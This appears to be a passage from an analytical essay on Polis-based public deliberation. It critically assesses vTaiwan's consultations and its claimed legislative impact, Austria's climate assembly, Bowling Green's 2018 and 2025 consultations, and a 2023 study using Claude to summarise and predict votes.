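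Tang had been more cautious earlier, saying that people had agreed on tax, displayed registration and insurance but that UberX "did not yet meet these promises". Tang also said that the existing vTaiwan process "doesn't work" for Uber, but this referred to the method vTaiwan used before it adopted Polis, not to the consultation itself.

### Alcohol sales and the count of 26 cases

vTaiwan's other well-known example is online alcohol sales. Taiwan's finance ministry had decided around 2011 to legalise them, but merchants, e-commerce platforms and groups worried about children buying liquor could not agree on the rules. In March 2016, about 450 people proposed and voted on solutions through vTaiwan. Within weeks they had recommended that only a few platforms and distributors should sell alcohol online, that customers should pay by credit card, and that they should collect their purchases at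 convenience stores. Megill told MIT Technology Review that the deadlock "resolved itself almost immediately".

By late April the government had put the recommendations into a draft bill and sent it to parliament. Tsai's administration took office the next month and withdrew all pending bills, and this one was never reintroduced. Nothing suggests that anyone objected to its content. The consultation had produced a workable compromise, but the change of government kept it from becoming law. The case has still been cited as a success. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, lists the end of the disagreement among vTaiwan's achievements. According to the transcript on archive.tw, a researcher on the team of Beth Noveck, who directs New York University's Governance Lab, told Tang in January 2020 that the team still regularly used the example.

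According to vTaiwan's website in August 2018, 80% of its 26 cases, or about 21, had led to "decisive government action". MIT Technology Review quotes the phrase without defining it. The phrase can't have meant that parliament had passed 21 laws, because Tang told Noveck's team in 2020 that a few of the cases had since moved from draft to law. It probably included draft bills and ministry regulations. Tang also described a vTaiwan discussion of cyberbullying in which everyone decided that no new law was needed. That could reasonably count as a decision, so such a tally may cover many different outcomes.

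Some cases led to acts of parliament. Nesta names a law on closely held companies, and MIT Technology Review names an act that lets financial firms test new technology on a small scale. If these accounts are right, both are better examples of influence on legislation than the Uber case. But they may not show what Polis can do, because the 26 cases presumably include the eleven that came before Uber, the first large trial of Polis.

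Later sources use the number to count pieces of legislation instead. Noveck's team asked Tang in 2020 about "26 pieces of legislation", and Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, write that vTaiwan has engaged over 200,000 people and contributed to 26 pieces of legislation. The participation figure is doubtful too. It averages about 7,700 people per case, far more than the 450 who discussed alcohol or the 2,000 or so who discussed Uber, and may include people who only visited the website.

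In their 2021 paper, Small and colleagues mention "hundreds of issues", which is much further from vTaiwan's own count of 26. Tang said in 2020 that civil servants had handled another 60 cases with methods based on vTaiwan, at two a month. That makes 86 in total, which may have reached a little over a hundred by the time the paper came out. Tang did not say how many of the 60 involved Polis.

### Binding power, Join and the officials

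Jason Hsu, an activist who helped start vTaiwan and later became an opposition legislator, called it "a tiger without teeth" in 2018 because the government did not have to act on its recommendations. C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, warned that vTaiwan could become "openwashing", a pretence of transparency, if the government ignored those recommendations, as it had with alcohol. Kao thought the government should have used vTaiwan for pension and labour reform, which mattered to far more people than digital business did. Karen Yu, a legislator from Tsai's party, said that vTaiwan was "not a huge priority" for the administration and had at times nearly ended. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, says that the government can refuse to discuss an issue there.

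Noveck was more hopeful in 2018, when she called vTaiwan "far more institutionalized" than similar projects elsewhere. She later concluded, in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, that its early success had no lasting effect on policymaking. She quoted Hsu, who said that the platform had not been used for any major decision since 2018 and that legislators didn't take it seriously. The number of cases supports Hsu's account. It was still 26 in January 2020, when Noveck's team asked Tang whether it had risen since 2018, with one consultation on electric scooters in progress. That consultation had produced agreement among the stakeholders but no regulation.

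Tang's main reply is that vTaiwan was never supposed to make law. It was supposed to explore new problems that officials knew little about, and to settle on a question that everyone could accept. Drafting and passing bills was parliament's job, and Tang did not want to compete with parliament's legitimacy. This division of labour is sensible, but it gives up much of Jaclyn Tsai's original offer to bind the government to the results. Tang also agreed with the critics about power, telling Noveck's team that without it "there really is nothing left" to such tools.

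An attempt to give vTaiwan binding power failed. The Digital Communications Act, a product of vTaiwan, would have required the cabinet to respond to citizen-led forums on issues that involved several ministries, but parliament had not passed it by January 2020. Tang blamed a technicality, saying the bill was out of date because it gave this duty to the cabinet and the president had promised a new digital ministry. Tang expected the law setting up that ministry to give vTaiwan binding power.

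Tang also replied that vTaiwan's methods had moved into government. Participation officers, civil servants who organise meetings between agencies and the public, had handled the 60 cases. On Join, anyone can start a petition. If it gets more than 5,000 signatures, an agency that agrees to take part must explain point by point what it accepts and rejects. This is close to the promise Barry described for vTaiwan, although the agency can still say no. Wu Min Hsuan, a Sunflower activist, considered Join much more productive than vTaiwan.

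One proposal on Join called for caning as a punishment for drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse, and more than 10,000 people voted on it. They began in three camps, one of which thought caning was too mild. As with Uber, they found common ground by moving away from the question that divided them, and they eventually agreed on points about preventing the crimes. In 2018 officials were considering alcohol locks and the confiscation of drunk drivers' cars.

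We can't infer much about Polis from Join's popularity, however, because Join uses Polis only for some discussions. Its ordinary pages set out arguments for and against a proposal, a design that Tang says came from the Icelandic website Better Reykjavik. The Computational Democracy Project says in its case study of vTaiwan that more than half of Taiwan's population has interacted with Join. In 2020 Tang gave a figure of over 10 million visitors, in a country of 23 million, and a visitor may only have read a page. A large response on Join also does not necessarily change a ministry's mind, as with the 7,000 comments on Article 103-1.

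### vTaiwan as a volunteer project

Taiwan got its digital ministry, with Tang as minister, but vTaiwan did not become part of the government. Tang had already described it in 2020 as closer to the civic technology community than to any minister, and as a weekly dinner meeting where volunteers tried out new ideas. It now runs without direct government support and has five to seven volunteers, according to Scrapbox's *vTaiwanは2025年現在は政府支援を受けていない* (2025) ("As of 2025, vTaiwan receives no government support"). In *Civic Technology and Its Role in Digital Democracy*, a study for the digital ministry, Liu and Chiang (2024) warn that partnerships of this kind are vulnerable to shifts in political will. vTaiwan is not among their four Taiwanese case studies.

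The volunteers still hold consultations on national policy. In December 2024 vTaiwan and the Taiwan Network Information Center, which manages the country's internet domain names, held a round table on what Taiwan should consider when regulating AI. They wanted to gather views for a proposed basic law on the subject. Yang and Bachmann helped design the method, which they call ReadTheRoom. The organisers used Polis to map opinions and pick out the statements that divided people. Participants then discussed these statements in person and marked their positions on a spectrum, so they could see how views shifted as they talked.

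This reverses the usual use of Polis by starting from the disagreements and leaving people to persuade each other in person. Organisers can also observe whether opinions change during the discussion, which is evidence the Uber consultation lacked. Yang and Bachmann report that the event gave useful insights for AI policy. That does not show that it affected the law, and vTaiwan no longer has a minister whose job is to make the government respond.

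## Bowling Green in 2018 and 2025, and Austria in 2022

vTaiwan began with an offer from a minister. The first consultation in Bowling Green, a city in Kentucky, was a newspaper's project. In February 2018 the Bowling Green Daily News and the American Assembly, a policy forum at Columbia University, launched the Bowling Green Civic Assembly. The plan, as Sergent (2018) reported in *First-ever civic assembly gives residents chance to be heard*, was for residents to vote on Polis from 4 to 14 February and so set the agenda for a town hall meeting and a workshop the following week. Joe Imel of the Daily News devised it with Sam Ford, a fellow at Columbia who lived in the city and whose firm later helped to run the much larger consultation of 2025.

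The conveners asked what should change to make the city and the surrounding Warren County a better place to live and work. According to *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report*, more than 2,000 people submitted over 600 statements and voted nearly 250,000 times. Participants averaged about 120 votes each, several times the average in Taiwan's Uber conversation.

People agreed about traffic, local development, job training, education and government accountability. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) adds internet access to the list. The software found two groups, which split over gay rights and immigration. One group overwhelmingly wanted a "fairness ordinance", a local law against discrimination based on sexual orientation, and the other opposed it. The groups also disagreed about requiring immigrants to learn English.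 Most of what people wanted to discuss was uncontroversial, as one might expect when the question is how to improve a town. But the consensus on those topics did not help local government decide whether to pass a fairness ordinance, which was within its power.

Small and colleagues put the turnout at 3% of the city's 65,000 people, compared with the 0.1% to 0.3% that such an exercise might typically attract. But the question covered the whole county, which had about 135,000 residents in 2020, judging by the growth figures in Warren County's *The BG2050 Initiative* (2026). As a share of the county's population, turnout was about 1.5%, which is still high.

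The makers also claim that the consultation had political effects. The Computational Democracy Project's *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization* says that residents use the results to hold their officials accountable for acting on the consensus, but it names no official, decision or policy. Before the consultation, the city manager, Kevin DeFebbo, called the assembly a great idea and told Sergent that he and many senior managers would attend both meetings. The city already surveyed residents every two years and had turned some of their suggestions into programmes, so it is plausible that officials took notice of the results.

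Seven years later, though, residents again widely agreed about traffic on Scottsville Road, the first complaint mentioned in Sergent's 2018 article, and they were still submitting statements about a fairness ordinance. This does not prove that officials ignored the results, because a fast-growing county can spend heavily on roads and still have traffic jams. But only the makers' own statements support the claim of accountability.

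### Testing a language model on the 2018 votes

In their 2023 paper, Small and colleagues used the Bowling Green data to test whether a language model could help run a conversation. Three of the nine authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, the model they tested. A good report on one conversation took dozens of hours of skilled analysis, and Polis's automatic report was too close to the raw data to be useful to a mayor.

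The researchers first had Claude sort the statements by topic. The version they used could process only about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so they fed it the statements in batches and merged the results. Claude produced five broad topics, each with narrower ones beneath it, and these matched what the researchers expected from their own analysis. They did not rigorously test whether repeated runs would produce the same topics.

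The first summaries were poorer. One stated that a group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis", without explaining what the group thought. A newer version of Claude could process 100,000 tokens, enough to take in the whole conversation and each group's votes at once. Its summaries made clear which group held which view on issues such as gay rights, marijuana and the minimum wage. The researchers judged them a marked improvement.

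They also asked Claude to write new statements that both groups might accept. It wrote, for example, that everyone wants a safe and thriving community. Nobody voted on these statements, so the experiment showed only that Claude could imitate the tone of a consensus statement.

In the most striking result, a language model with no special training used a participant's earlier votes to estimate the chance that the same person would agree with another statement. Its estimates were almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that people agreed in about 90% of the cases to which it gave a 90% chance. Calibration is an easier test than it sounds. Most statements on Polis win more agreement than disagreement, and a forecaster who knew nothing about individual participants would be perfectly calibrated if they gave every statement the average rate of agreement. The model was at least 90% confident in most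 cases, which suggests that it did better than such a forecaster, but calibration alone does not measure how much better.

Predicted votes could fill the empty cells of the matrix and so improve the grouping. Small and colleagues insist that such predictions should serve "only to amplify participants' voices, never to replace them". They reject simulated participants on ethical and performance grounds. A model's predictions may be wrong for people whose opinions don't follow the usual ideological lines. Simulation would also deprive people of what they gain from taking part, such as a better understanding of their neighbours, and could destroy trust in the results.

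This limit is hard to maintain, because more than 90% of the cells may be empty in a large conversation, so a matrix that a model had completed would consist mostly of predictions. Publishing the real and predicted totals side by side, one of the paper's safeguards, would at least let readers see this. Models have improved a lot since 2023, which weakens the objection about accuracy but not the one about participation. In a separate project, Anthropic used Polis to gather public input on the rules a model should follow.

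### Austria's climate assembly

In Austria, Polis supplemented a body that met in person. The *Klimarat*, or Citizens' Climate Council, brought together 84 randomly selected people for six weekends in the first half of 2022 to recommend climate measures to the government. After the fourth weekend, its organisers opened five Polis conversations, on energy, housing, mobility, food and land use, and production and consumption. Paice and Rausch, who ran the exercise, describe it in *Creating an online conversation between a nation and a mini-public*, which includes Small in its acknowledgements. A front-page story in Austria's largest tabloid drew many participants on the first day, and in twelve days 5,000 to 6,000 people submitted 5,761 statements and cast 833,000 votes.

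According to the Austrian Parliament's *Anfragebeantwortung* ("Reply to a parliamentary question"), the assembly wanted to test how acceptable its draft recommendations were and to collect widely supported ideas from the public. These aims conflicted because people submitted so many ideas that the assembly's own statements, about 100 in all, were hard to find among them. Some members complained that their friends had to vote on hundreds of statements before reaching one of the assembly's. The organisers then labelled those statements "Climate Council:" and for a time showed them to voters first. Paice and Rausch concede that the label may have influenced voters and that the change slightly skewed the grouping.

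In all five conversations, participants divided into a larger group that favoured urgent climate measures and a smaller, more sceptical one. On housing, for example, 64% of the larger group agreed that replacing old heating systems should be compulsory, while 72% of the smaller group disagreed. Participants widely agreed on reducing food waste, making products repairable and improving rural public transport.

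The Polis results had little effect on the assembly. Members received summaries two days before their fifth weekend. They then had less than four hours to consider both the summaries and the scientists' comments on their drafts, and many groups gave priority to the scientists' comments. Support on Polis reassured some groups that the public would accept their ideas, and one group turned a cluster of public suggestions into a recommendation. The assembly's final list of 93 recommendations included lower speeds on roads and, as an option, car-free city centres, although both subjects had divided Polis voters.

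Two university teams evaluated the assembly. Buzogány, Ehs and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Report of the Austrian Climate Citizens' Assembly*, studied its selection, proceedings and results. Praprotnik, Ingruber and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Report of the Austrian 'Klimarat'*, surveyed its members and the public. According to an August 2022 evaluation report quoted by Paice and Rausch, the members interviewed judged the Polis exercise "exclusively critically", though they praised the idea of involving the public. There may have been few interviews, since Praprotnik and colleagues spoke to only eight members. But the criticism did not come from general discontent, since members gave the assembly as a whole an average mark of 1.4 on a scale where 1 is the best.

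Some members objected that nobody could tell how representative the voters were. Paice and Rausch reply that the map of opinion is useful even if the sizes of the groups are wrong. They have a point. Praprotnik and colleagues found that the members worried more about climate change than the public did, so the sceptical group's votes could have shown them where to expect resistance. But the organisers had not explained this use to the members, and had presented Polis mainly as a way to get feedback on their drafts. Paice and Rausch now think it would have been better to hold the conversations much earlier.

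### "What Could BG Be?"

Bowling Green used Polis again in 2025, with a different convener. Warren County had about 150,000 residents at the end of that year, and the local chamber of commerce projects 233,000 by 2050. Doug Gorman, the elected head of the county government, had started a planning project called BG 2050, in which about 100 local leaders worked in eight groups on subjects such as housing and public health. Gorman told Google Cloud that a traditional town hall meeting might attract eight people, and the online conversation, "What Could BG Be?", was meant to reach the other residents.

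The county government led the planning project. Innovation Engine, the strategy firm that Ford co-founded, managed it and oversaw the website. Jigsaw, a Google unit, created the online conversation with the firm's help and analysed the results. The Computational Democracy Project supplied Polis. Darshana Narayanan, a founding member of that organisation, managed the conversation locally.

Voting ran for a month and ended on 17 March. Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050* that ten days before the end, participants had submitted about 5,500 statements, and nearly 3,500 remained after moderation. Moderators had removed the rest, mainly for repeating other statements. The organisers reserved the last week for voting. By the end, according to Warren County, nearly 8,000 people had cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 statements.

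In 2025 the average participant cast about 130 votes, roughly as many as in 2018, when there were some 600 statements. Those votes covered only about 3% of the 4,000 statements in 2025, which makes the opinion groups less reliable. The bug that switched off routing also dates from March 2025.

Sensemaker, Jigsaw's language-model tool, then sorted the statements into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and summarised them, tasks that Small and colleagues had tried with Claude two years earlier. The organisers released the summaries on an interactive website in April. Some have the same weakness as Claude's first attempts. The education summary, which appears in the Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* (2025), lists the curriculum, school choice and adult education as subjects of discussion but does not make clear what residents wanted done about them.

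The votes are more informative, though the most quotable of them are weak evidence. The newspaper lists several statements without a single disagree vote:

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Improve and beautify Old Louisville Road | 58 | 0 |
| Build stormwater infrastructure around the Barren River | 52 | 0 |
| Colleges and local industries should train graduates for in-demand careers | 52 | 0 |
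| Affordable housing for young people | 29 | 0 |
| Continue to expand the Shake Rag district and support its local businesses | 28 | 0 |

Each of these counts comes from less than 1% of the participants, and the average statement received about 250 votes. If 95% of all voters agreed with a statement and 5% disagreed, the first 29 votes would still be unanimous more than one time in five. Among 4,000 statements, some will be unanimous by chance. Support for riverfront redevelopment, which Gorman said had over 80% positive feedback, may well be a more reliable result than any of the unanimous ones.

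Residents also strongly supported more sidewalks, farmland protection and better-paid jobs. They disliked the idea of more billboards along the interstate highway and of marketing Bowling Green as an "AI capital". They were divided over nuclear energy and fluoride in the water.

### Who the 8,000 were

Gorman and Yasmin Green of Jigsaw wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Coastal elites talk AI. Middle America puts it to work* that one in ten residents had joined in. That is roughly true of the city, which has about 80,000 people. But Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* explains that the website invited anyone who lives, works or spends time in Warren County. The nearly 8,000 participants equal about one in nineteen of the county's population, and some may have lived elsewhere. Both writers had reason to prefer the larger fraction, since Gorman was promoting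 a county project and Green a Google product.

Even one in nineteen is a remarkable turnout for local planning, but the participants were self-selected, as in the Uber consultation. The organisers collected no demographic information, which Narayanan told Horowitz made it difficult to know who was missing. The organisers tried to reach rural residents, immigrants and people from a range of economic backgrounds, but without data on who voted, nobody can tell how well they succeeded. Austria's organisers had also chosen not to collect demographic information three years earlier, which gave the assembly's members a reason to discount the results.

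### From votes to plans

The votes have gone into two plans. One is the next comprehensive plan for the city and county, due in the 2027 planning cycle, which will guide zoning and public investment. To prepare for it, analysts combined the votes with the BG 2050 groups' discussions to create a Consensus Index. Like Polis's own score, the index measures how evenly support or opposition is spread across the opinion groups, not just overall popularity. It sorts clusters of ideas into those with broad support, those that people in all groups dislike and those that divide the groups. This is a sensible way to use the data, because planners can see where to expect conflict as well as support. But the index is only as reliable as the opinion groups it uses.

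The other is the BG 2050 strategic plan, which the organisers presented to the county's governing body, the Fiscal Court, on 30 April 2026. It has nine priority initiatives. The eight groups of local leaders had reviewed the public's votes together and combined them with their own ideas, and Innovation Engine merged the groups' proposals. The plan does not give the votes behind any initiative, so readers have to make the comparison themselves:

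| Subject | Residents' votes in 2025 | Strategic plan of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Riverfront | Over 80% positive | Restaurants, music and recreation, adding to parks and whitewater activities already in development |
| Farmland and green space | Very strong support for protection | A study of a land trust and new zoning |
| Traffic | Strong support for action, especially on Scottsville Road | Shuttles for workers and more greenways, but no measure against road congestion |
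| Technology | Strong support for new businesses, only mild support for a "tech hub" and dislike of an "AI capital" | Two initiatives on attracting talent and supporting start-ups, with shared AI and robotics facilities |

The strategic plan matches the votes on the riverfront and farmland, but on technology it reflects the leaders' enthusiasm more than the residents'. It is surprising that the plan omits road congestion, since people agreed about traffic in two consultations. However, a separate regional body plans transport projects, and the comprehensive plan has a chapter on transport. The strategic plan also proposes a larger convention centre and a place on Kentucky's Bourbon Trail, a tourist route of distilleries. Residents may have wanted these too, but the plan contains no evidence that they did.

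So far the consultation has supplied material for planning, which is more than its 2018 predecessor can be shown to have done. The strategic plan does not show that the county has adopted, funded or built anything because residents voted for it. The plan describes its contents as recommendations and includes no budget. The riverfront comes closest to a finished result, but the plan treats the parks there as existing projects to build on. Gorman had told residents during the voting that decision-makers could "take a look at" the outcome, so officials were free to ignore it, as they were with vTaiwan. A year is a short time in a 25-year plan, and the zoning decisions that follow the comprehensive plan will be a better test. The organisers want to repeat the consultation as part of five-year planning cycles, which would let residents check what became of their earlier votes.

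Warren County's list of press coverage includes local reports from November 2025 that the consultation had inspired a national polling project called "We the People". According to a Forbes headline on the list from that August, Google and the pollster Scott Rasmussen would use AI to survey Americans' political views.
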